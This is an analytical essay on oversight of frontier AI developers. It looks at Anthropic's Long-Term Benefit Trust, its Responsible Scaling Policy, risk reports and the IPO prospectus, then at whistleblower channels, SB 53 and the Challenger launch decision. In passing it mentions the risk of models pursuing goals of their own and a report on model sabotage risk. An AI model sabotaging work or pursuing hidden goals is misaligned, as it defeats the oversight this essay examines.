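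The trust's main power comes from a special share, called Class T, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong in early October 2026, listed who had elected each director. The trust was entitled to fill four of the seven seats. It had elected Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell and Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan, and its fourth seat was vacant. Shareholders had elected the other three, who included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, Daniela Amodei.

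The vacancy left six directors, who could split evenly on a vote. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break ties and is also one of the two people who propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), so he could have decided a tied vote on his own proposal.

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can block important decisions. However, version 3.4 of the RSP gives the trust only a right to be consulted on amendments. That version took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic does not appear to have replaced it by early December. If the board ignored the trustees' advice, the trustees could replace the directors they had elected, and a new majority could reverse the change, but it could not undo any training done in the meantime. Replacing directors over a test threshold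 would also be a drastic step, and the trustees would need strong evidence to justify it.

### What the trustees learn, and from whom

Most of Anthropic's commitments to the trust in the RSP concern Risk Reports, its assessments of the catastrophic risks from its models and of its defences against them. The company's experts draft each report, and executives then approve it.

| What the trustees receive | Who prepares it | What it can tell them about a proposed policy change |
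|---|---|---|
| Regular briefings | Anthropic | Whether a model in training is close to a threshold |
| Risk Reports, every three to six months | Anthropic's experts and executives | Which thresholds existing models have crossed, and how well the safeguards work |
| Internal feedback on each Risk Report | Anthropic's employees | Where staff disagree with the company's view of the risk |
| The Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals | Anthropic | Which safety work the company plans to do |
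| External review of a Risk Report | An outside organisation the trust has approved | Whether the report leaves out something important |

The briefings may be the most important item in the table, because a Risk Report does not have to cover a model that is still in training. It covers the models Anthropic has released and any model in internal use that the company judges to pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones. In the example of the 40 hacking tasks, the report could leave out the model that had solved 18 of them. The trustees would then hear about that model only if someone mentioned it at a briefing, and the RSP does not specify how often briefings take place or which test scores they must include.

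The latest Risk Report can also be about seven months out of date when the trustees need it, because each report describes the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication and the next one may follow six months later. If Anthropic determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than any it has analysed publicly, it must publish a separate analysis within 30 days, but that period starts only when Anthropic makes the determination.

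The trustees' information about incidents is less complete. Each Risk Report must describe noteworthy cases in which the company departed from the safeguards in the previous report. If someone switched off a monitor for a week, the report should mention it, but it need not list every near miss. The board receives quarterly updates on suspected breaches of the RSP, but the policy does not commit the company to sending these to the trust.

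To check the wording of a policy change, the trustees could start with the public record. On its website, Anthropic described version 3.1 of the RSP, from April 2026, as two minor updates and some edits for style and clarity. The policy's changelog lists a third change, to how the company uses internal feedback on Risk Reports. That feedback is one of the few things the trust receives that management did not write. Anthropic published a line-by-line comparison, and the change may well have been harmless, but trustees who read only the website's summary would have missed it.

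No item in the table is designed to show what a proposed change would permit in practice. To find out, the trustees would have to ask management to apply the old and new texts to the same models, or find someone else who could.

### Fewer readers of the full report

Until July 2026, Anthropic had to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who had ordinary clearance. Version 3.4 of the policy requires it to share the unredacted reports with at least 200 employees and to give everyone else with ordinary clearance a minimally redacted version. The company said some details relevant to its risk assessment were too sensitive for wider circulation, especially as it was growing.

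That is a reasonable security concern, but the change makes it harder for employees to correct a report that misleads the trust. Suppose 4,000 employees have ordinary clearance and five of them know a redacted passage is wrong. Under the old rule, all five could read the passage. If Anthropic instead chose 200 readers at random, there would be only a 23% chance of including any of the five. The company would presumably choose people with relevant expertise, which would improve the odds, but the RSP does not require this or specify who picks the readers.

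### Outside reviewers

Version 3.2 of the policy, from April 2026, gave the trust two powers that depend less on management's goodwill. The trustees can request an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report and keep the review private. They can also refuse a reviewer Anthropic proposes. Without a request, Anthropic must commission a review only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and omits information that an outside safety researcher would consider important. The trust can decide for itself that the omissions are that serious.

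A reviewer first judges whether the report contains enough information to assess the risks. This is the RSP's best remedy for selective information, because someone who has tested dangerous capabilities may notice which comparisons are missing. The reviewing organisation cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers cannot have close personal relationships with anyone there. Reviewers must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish whatever they like, including complaints about how the company treated them.

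However, reviewers have no guaranteed right to inspect the test logs behind a report. They also get the report up to a week after the trustees do, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days, so the trustees might wait more than five weeks for an independent opinion. Anthropic hopes to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report, but has not committed to this. The RSP also sets no minimum period for consulting the trust on a policy change, so the board could vote before a review was ready.

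The trust cannot request a review of a proposed amendment, but it could request a review of the part of the latest Risk Report that covers the threshold that management wants to change. If the trustees routinely did this for every important threshold, they would have some independent evidence before management proposed a change.

About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check on whether it has followed the RSP's main procedures. The check covers compliance with procedure, not the quality of the result, so it might reveal that the company failed to consult the trust about an amendment but would be unlikely to reveal that the consultation was a ten-minute call the evening before the vote.

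### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0 dropped Anthropic's pledge to pause, which makes it the best test so far of what consultation achieves. Anthropic had described version 2.2 as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The stricter measures are mostly in the second group, which the company "cannot commit to following" on its own. An appendix keeps two conditional promises to delay. Anthropic will delay if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are weaker. Anthropic itself judges whether these conditions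 hold and, according to the policy, will often lack the information to do so.

Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers may set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Suppose, as an invented example, that Anthropic's models add 1 percentage point to the risk of a catastrophe and its rivals' models add 5, for a total of 6. A pause by Anthropic would make the world less safe if the rivals' share rose to 6.5 because nobody was setting a better example, but safer if it rose only to 5.5. The argument depends on whether a pause would increase the rivals' risk by more than the 1 point it removes. Nobody can measure that increase directly, and a company that wants to keep building has an incentive to estimate it high.

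The amendment rule in version 3.4 would have required Anthropic to consult the trust about such a change, and presumably the company did so in February. But the changelog does not record what the trustees thought, what documents they saw or whether their advice altered the text. Consultation leaves little evidence even when management follows the advice, and none when management ignores it. The trust could make later cases easier to assess by publishing its opinion of each major amendment. Anthropic (2026) already gives the trustees space for a closing commentary in its annual Public Benefit Report, where these opinions would fit naturally.

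Outsiders can at least identify facts the trustees needed, including how close Anthropic's models were to the old limits. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite took effect, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have required the company to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. But Anthropic added that ruling the threshold out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, so this does not look like an attempt to avoid the work. Still, Anthropic was replacing its rules when it could barely show that its models were within the old limits, and the trustees should have asked what it expected from its next model.

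They also needed to know how much the new text left to judgement. The board's control over the tests had already weakened in October 2024, when version 2.0 replaced tests specified in advance with a general duty to show that models were well short of each threshold. Anthropic said its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. Version 3.0 went further by dropping lists of required safeguards for future models in favour of "strong arguments" that the risk is low. This is more flexible than a fixed list, which can become outdated, but it also lets management accept a weaker argument without proposing an amendment.

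Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, so it rests on trust in the company. He found little in it that seemed likely to bind Anthropic in an important way. The criticism is fair, but it also applies to the earlier versions, because the board could always amend the promise to pause, and in February it did. If the company would not have kept that promise under pressure, a weaker and more honest policy may be an improvement, because governments and the public can plan around it.

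The trust gained its powers over outside reviews two months after the rewrite. Anthropic has not explained why. The trustees may have asked for the change after learning in February how little they could check, or someone else's criticism may have prompted it.

### The veto over comparisons with competitors

The trust can veto a Risk Report when Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk, but justifies going ahead mainly because its own models add relatively little to that risk. Mowshowitz counted such approval points among the most important parts of version 3.0. In effect, the trustees can reject this collective action argument in a particular case, although they had no veto over the rewrite that made it part of the policy.

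Management has considerable influence over whether this veto applies. The trust votes only if the comparison plays "a major role", and the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets that phrase. Executives who wanted to avoid a vote could argue that the risk was low in absolute terms, so no comparison was needed. They would then have to defend that claim to the public and to their own staff, which might be harder than winning the trustees' approval.

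When the veto does apply, the report must cover how Anthropic's models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how the comparison affected the decision, and what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The trustees will find the comparison hardest to check, because even Anthropic knows little about its rivals' unreleased models and the trust has no access to those companies. For this decision, outside testers who work with several developers might be more useful than trust staff with full access to Anthropic's records.

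The approval rule still gives the trustees a stronger position than consultation does. They can withhold approval until they have seen the evidence behind a comparison, much as OpenAI's safety committee can delay a launch by asking for more data. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, asks how the company would settle a disagreement between management, the board and the trust, and who would make sure the company obtained the approvals before going ahead. If Anthropic were already using a model internally when the trust refused approval, stopping that use would be much more disruptive than not starting it.

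### The share prospectus

Anthropic filed a prospectus for its planned stock market listing on 26 October 2026, and according to its *Announcements*, it began presenting the offer to investors on 10 November. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes three special classes of shares, none of which carries a right to profits.

| Class | Who holds it | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| T | The trust | The election and removal of a majority of directors |
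| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus expressly denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy. The trust's influence therefore depends mainly on which directors it chooses and how good its advice is.

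Some of those directors are well placed to help the trust. The board has a safety and risk committee, and KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, names Narasimhan and Liddell as its members. The trust elected both. They may learn things there that the trustees would not hear at a briefing, though as directors they may not be free to share everything. They also depend on management for much of what they know, as Boeing's directors did after the company set up a similar committee.

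Because a single holder, the trust, elects most of Anthropic's directors, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the rule that the committee for nominating directors and overseeing governance must be independent. Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee.

A right to staff, a budget or the company's records would do more to keep the trust informed than any of these votes. The prospectus's cover summarizes the trust's votes and independence but mentions no such right. Early commentary on the trust agreement, which Anthropic filed as an exhibit, has mostly concerned who can enforce it. Sharma reports that outside shareholders can sue only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant voting power for a year. At the $1.5 trillion valuation Reuters expected, a tenth of all the shares would be worth $150 billion, and a tenth of the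 voting shares somewhat less. The trustees, the company and the founders' holding company can also enforce the agreement.

This makes the trust agreement a much better place for information rights than the RSP. The briefings, the power to request a review and the veto over reviewers all appear in the RSP, a voluntary policy that the board can amend after consulting the trust. Management could propose removing all three, and the trustees could not block the change. The change would attract attention because Anthropic must publish every amendment. But the trust would be in an awkward position if it found management withholding information and its right to that information depended on management's support.

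### Who can overrule the trust

The trust's original design let a supermajority of shareholders overrule it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a required supermajority that would grow as the company's technology became more powerful. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that the details were secret and that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. The filing has answered some of these objections. In Mowshowitz's reading, the founders can now overrule the trust if the employees join them, and the trust will run the company once enough founders have left.

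Employees know far more about Anthropic's models than ordinary shareholders do, so their involvement could protect the trust from an attack by founders who were clearly in the wrong. But many of them probably own shares whose value would fall if the trust delayed a major model. OpenAI's staff overwhelmingly backed Sam Altman in 2023, when the board had shown them no evidence against him. If Anthropic's trustees removed directors over a safety dispute, they would need evidence they could show to thousands of employees within days, and a confidential briefing from management would be of little use for that.

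### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic also plans to have outside evaluators work inside the company. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the company would do this without waiting for the rest of the industry. If these evaluators had access like that of OpenAI's embedded assessors, they could see a model's scores while it was still in training, which would fill the largest gap in the trust's information.

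No published material about the plan appears to require the evaluators to report to the trust. The trust's veto over outside reviewers probably doesn't cover them either, since it applies to people who review Risk Reports. If the evaluators report only to management, the trustees will get their findings only as part of a briefing. Anthropic could avoid this fairly easily by sending the trust every finding at the same time as management and letting the trustees choose some of the questions the evaluators investigate. It could also require the trust's consent to end an evaluator's contract, so that management couldn't quietly drop an evaluator over an unwelcome finding.

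A plan in the RSP would make such evaluators more useful. Anthropic intends to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and to use AI to search them for security threats, worrying behaviour by staff or models, and training that departs from its published principles. If an evaluator could search those logs for the trust, the trust would have audit access. A trustee who was told that no model was near a threshold could then have the claim checked the same day.

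## Reporting channels from safety staff to directors and trustees

A company's records may show what a model scored on a test without showing that the engineer who wrote the test distrusts the result. A direct channel lets that engineer tell a director or trustee without going through a manager. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 is a well-documented case of what can happen without such a channel.

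### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because a joint in one of its booster rockets failed. The day before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had learned that the launch temperature might be about 26°F (−3°C). The rubber O-rings that sealed the joints had never flown below 53°F (12°C), and the engineers feared that cold rubber would seal too slowly. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission on the accident, reconstructed what happened next.

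In a long telephone conference that evening, Thiokol's head of engineering, Robert Lund, advised NASA officials not to launch below 53°F. One official said he was "appalled", and another disputed the reasoning. Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Two engineers kept arguing against the launch until a senior manager told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision, and Thiokol recommended launching. When NASA asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, nobody spoke.

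More senior NASA officials, who had not joined the call, had to give the final approval. Shortly after the call, two of its participants phoned the shuttle programme's manager about the booster recovery ships but did not mention the O-rings. One of them later explained that his level of management had been responsible for the question and had resolved it. The programme manager, the launch director and two other senior officials told the commission that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

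Officials have an obvious reason to say this after a disaster, and the engineers' evidence was not conclusive. Soot had also got past a seal on a warm flight, at 75°F, and the engineers could not quantify the danger. But contractors normally had to show NASA that a flight was safe, and Lund admitted that his side had tried that evening to prove it was unsafe. A senior official who knew that most of Thiokol's engineers objected would have needed only enough doubt to justify waiting for a warmer day.

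NASA had asked everyone on the launch team to call if a problem arose, but this failed because the managers in between decided what counted as a problem. A consent body could guard against this by requiring management to attach the technical staff's first recommendation to every proposal and state who made any changes and why.

### What the law gives AI safety staff

California's Senate Bill 53 gives some AI employees an anonymous way to raise concerns with directors. It requires large developers to set up an internal process for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's transparency rules. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly, except with any officer or director whom a report accuses of wrongdoing.

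The wording suggests that directors should see the reports themselves, which would make this channel fairly direct, but it may be slow. In the example of the 40 hacking tasks, suppose the engineer who wrote them reports the model's score of 18 just after a quarterly update. The next update could be 13 weeks away. If the model gains one task a week, it would score 31 by then, above even the threshold of 30 that the executives wanted.

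The law may also not cover what the engineer has to report. It covers dangers and violations, but a consent body needs any fact that could change its vote. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Leaving a test score out of a memo probably doesn't create such a risk, and raising a threshold before a model reaches it breaks no rule.

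The law limits the process to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", but it is unclear who qualifies. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research group, says this could cover everyone who works on information security or only a small safety team. Contractors are not covered. A committee analysis for the California Assembly records that lawmakers removed them from the bill, although AI companies often use contractors to test models.

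California's SB 53 may not protect an employee who reports to a consent body outside the company. It protects reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate. A company director probably has authority over staff, but a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, who only helps elect directors, may not. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee but cannot sit on the company's board, may not have it either. Kolter should at least see the quarterly reports to OpenAI's directors, because he receives any safety information they get. SB 53 does not require Anthropic to send these reports to its trust.

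The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects a wider group, including contractors as well as employees. It requires companies with at least 50 workers to run an internal channel and respond within three months. It also protects relatives, which LawAI considers important in the San Francisco area, where both partners in a couple often work in AI. The EU's AI Act extends the directive to breaches of the Act, and the European Commission's AI Office has opened its own channel for reporting them. But under the directive, an impartial person or department handles internal reports and need not pass them to the board or to a trust.

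The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI employees. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in January 2027. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Grassley and Senator Chris Coons also proposed nearly identical protections in June 2026, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. That bill was still before Congress in early December.

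Grassley's bill protects reports of a "substantial and specific" danger and sets no minimum number of deaths. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, object that the bill also requires the company to have failed "to appropriately respond", so an employer could defend itself by pointing to almost any response. The bill protects reports to supervisors, colleagues who can investigate, regulators, law enforcement and Congress. A trustee does not clearly fit any of these categories.

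Three newer bills would rely more on outside testers. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) rate the SAFE AI Act as the strongest of the three. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Employees might find it easier to mention a worry to an on-site evaluator than to file a formal report, but the evaluator would work for the government and might not be free to tell the consent body.

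### What the companies promise

In 2024 OpenAI's contracts discouraged even former employees from criticising the company. Sayidali and colleagues recount that Daniel Kokotajlo, a departing researcher, refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement and so risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter to AI companies. Its requests included an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts.

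OpenAI published its *Raising Concerns Policy* in October 2024. Employees can use an anonymous hotline, and the policy recognises their right to go to government agencies. But OpenAI does not appear to have promised publicly that its directors or the Safety and Security Committee will see the original reports. If the company's staff summarise them first, Kolter will get the same summary as the other directors.

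Anthropic has clearer rules about what its directors must be told. In February 2026 it revised its policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, adding reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach. It published the new version in March. Staff can still report to the Responsible Scaling Officer or another executive, but any report about that officer's conduct must go to at least one director. The quarterly updates to the board must include reports that the company could not substantiate, so executives cannot keep a complaint from the directors just by rejecting it. Executives must tell the board promptly if they confirm a report that involves a material safety risk.

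Directors may see only management's account of a report, unless it concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy does not require the company to attach the original. Trustees may not receive even that account. Anthropic promises that non-disparagement clauses will not stop employees from raising safety concerns or from revealing that the clauses exist.

The reporting policy is also limited to breaches of the RSP. Proposing to weaken the RSP is not a breach, so an engineer who thought the case for the change was misleading would have nothing to report under the policy. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, noted that the first published version was explicitly not a complete whistleblowing policy. Anthropic could fill this gap by inviting confidential comments from employees on every proposed amendment and sending them unedited to the board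 and the trust.

### Do hotlines work?

Anthropic uses NAVEX, a company that runs hotlines for many large employers, to take anonymous reports. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed more than a million reports that employees of US public companies had made through NAVEX. A one-standard-deviation increase in hotline use, a typical difference between companies, was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less paid in settlements over three years.

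This does not show that the hotlines prevented the lawsuits, because well-run companies may both encourage reports and break fewer rules. Most hotline reports also concern ordinary workplace matters such as harassment or theft, which are much easier to recognise than a badly designed test for dangerous capabilities. But the findings suggest that a quiet hotline should not reassure directors. If a company with hundreds of safety staff receives no reports for a year, directors should find out whether employees know about the channel and trust it.

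For *Paper versus Practice* (2020), Eugene Soltes tested the hotlines of nearly 250 companies by contacting them about supposed misconduct. About a fifth had obstacles that would have hindered a real report. The companies advertised these hotlines, so a written policy is weak evidence that a report will get through.

Soltes studied how companies handled a report, but not whether it reached their directors. A consent body could extend his method to test this. With the chair's agreement, an outsider could submit a realistic safety concern and record how many days it took to reach a director, and in what form. If the submission mentioned a score of 18 and the directors heard only of "a question about test calibration", they would know that someone was filtering the reports.

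### Fear, shares and confidentiality

Many employees will not use a reporting channel, even one that works, because they fear for their jobs. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and Sayidali and colleagues argue that this uncertainty itself discourages other employees from speaking up.

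California makes retaliation cases easier for employees to win. An employee only has to show that a protected report probably contributed to the dismissal, and the company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. However, the state can fine a company no more than $10,000 for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53, so a lawsuit for damages would be a bigger threat than the fine.

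Anonymity offers limited protection when few people know the facts. If four engineers worked on the hacking tasks, management could probably guess which of them had complained, and LawAI notes that SB 53 does not explicitly forbid a company from trying to find out. A covered employee who uses the internal process in good faith, as the law allows, may still be unprotected against retaliation, because protection requires "reasonable cause" to believe the report, which is a higher standard.

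Employees who own shares have a reason to stay silent even if nobody would punish them. Suppose an engineer has $5 million in company shares and expects a delay to the next model to reduce their value by 4%. A report that delayed the model would cost the engineer $200,000. Whistleblower laws compensate people for retaliation, not for a fall in the share price that their report helped cause. Dismissal could cost even more, because the employee might lose unvested shares, and Gitau and colleagues warn that courts have not settled whether federal remedies cover those.

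Reports can also be wrong or incomplete. An engineer may not know that a colleague has already repeated a test, and a manager may report a rival for personal reasons. In 2023, OpenAI's directors relied on documents that Sutskever and Murati had selected. A consent body should therefore treat a report as a reason to look for evidence. If only one in five reports of a missing test result were right, and each took a day to check, the body would find a real omission for every five days of work, on average. Without audit access, it would have to either ignore the reports or block a change based on reports that were usually wrong.

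Companies can reasonably object that sharing reports with more people raises the risk of a leak, but directors and trustees can accept the same confidentiality duties as employees, and most reports don't need to include technical secrets. It is harder to protect the employee while being fair to the executive. A body can often do both by asking a question that doesn't reveal its source. For example, if it asks for every score on the hacking tasks since January, management has to disclose the 18 without learning who mentioned it.

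### Regular private meetings

Executives may share less with a body that talks to their staff without telling them. In Adams and Ferreira's model, a chief executive who fears interference tells the board less, so a direct channel to staff could reduce what management shares. This would be a serious loss, since management often knows the subject best. The loss would probably be greatest if the body met employees only when it suspected something, because every meeting would then look like an accusation.

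Regular meetings avoid much of this problem. The New York Stock Exchange requires audit committees to meet internal and outside auditors separately from management. A safety body could similarly meet a dozen safety employees of its own choosing each quarter, one at a time. If one of them revealed a problem, management could not identify the person from the calendar. Employees could also raise a worry without deciding whether it was serious enough for a formal report. Without an internal route they trust, employees may leave and take documents with them, as Haugen did at Facebook.

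OpenAI's SSC could probably start meeting privately with safety staff without new powers, because the agreement with California gives the nonprofit the access to employees that it reasonably needs. Anthropic's trustees can ask for private meetings too, but the company promises them briefings in its RSP, not private meetings with its staff.

Before a vote on a policy change, the body should also show these employees management's memo. Boeing's engineers could not correct the training group's false impression of MCAS if they did not know the group had it. The engineer who wrote the hacking tasks might not think to report the score of 18, since everyone on the team already knows it, but would probably notice at once that the memo left it out.
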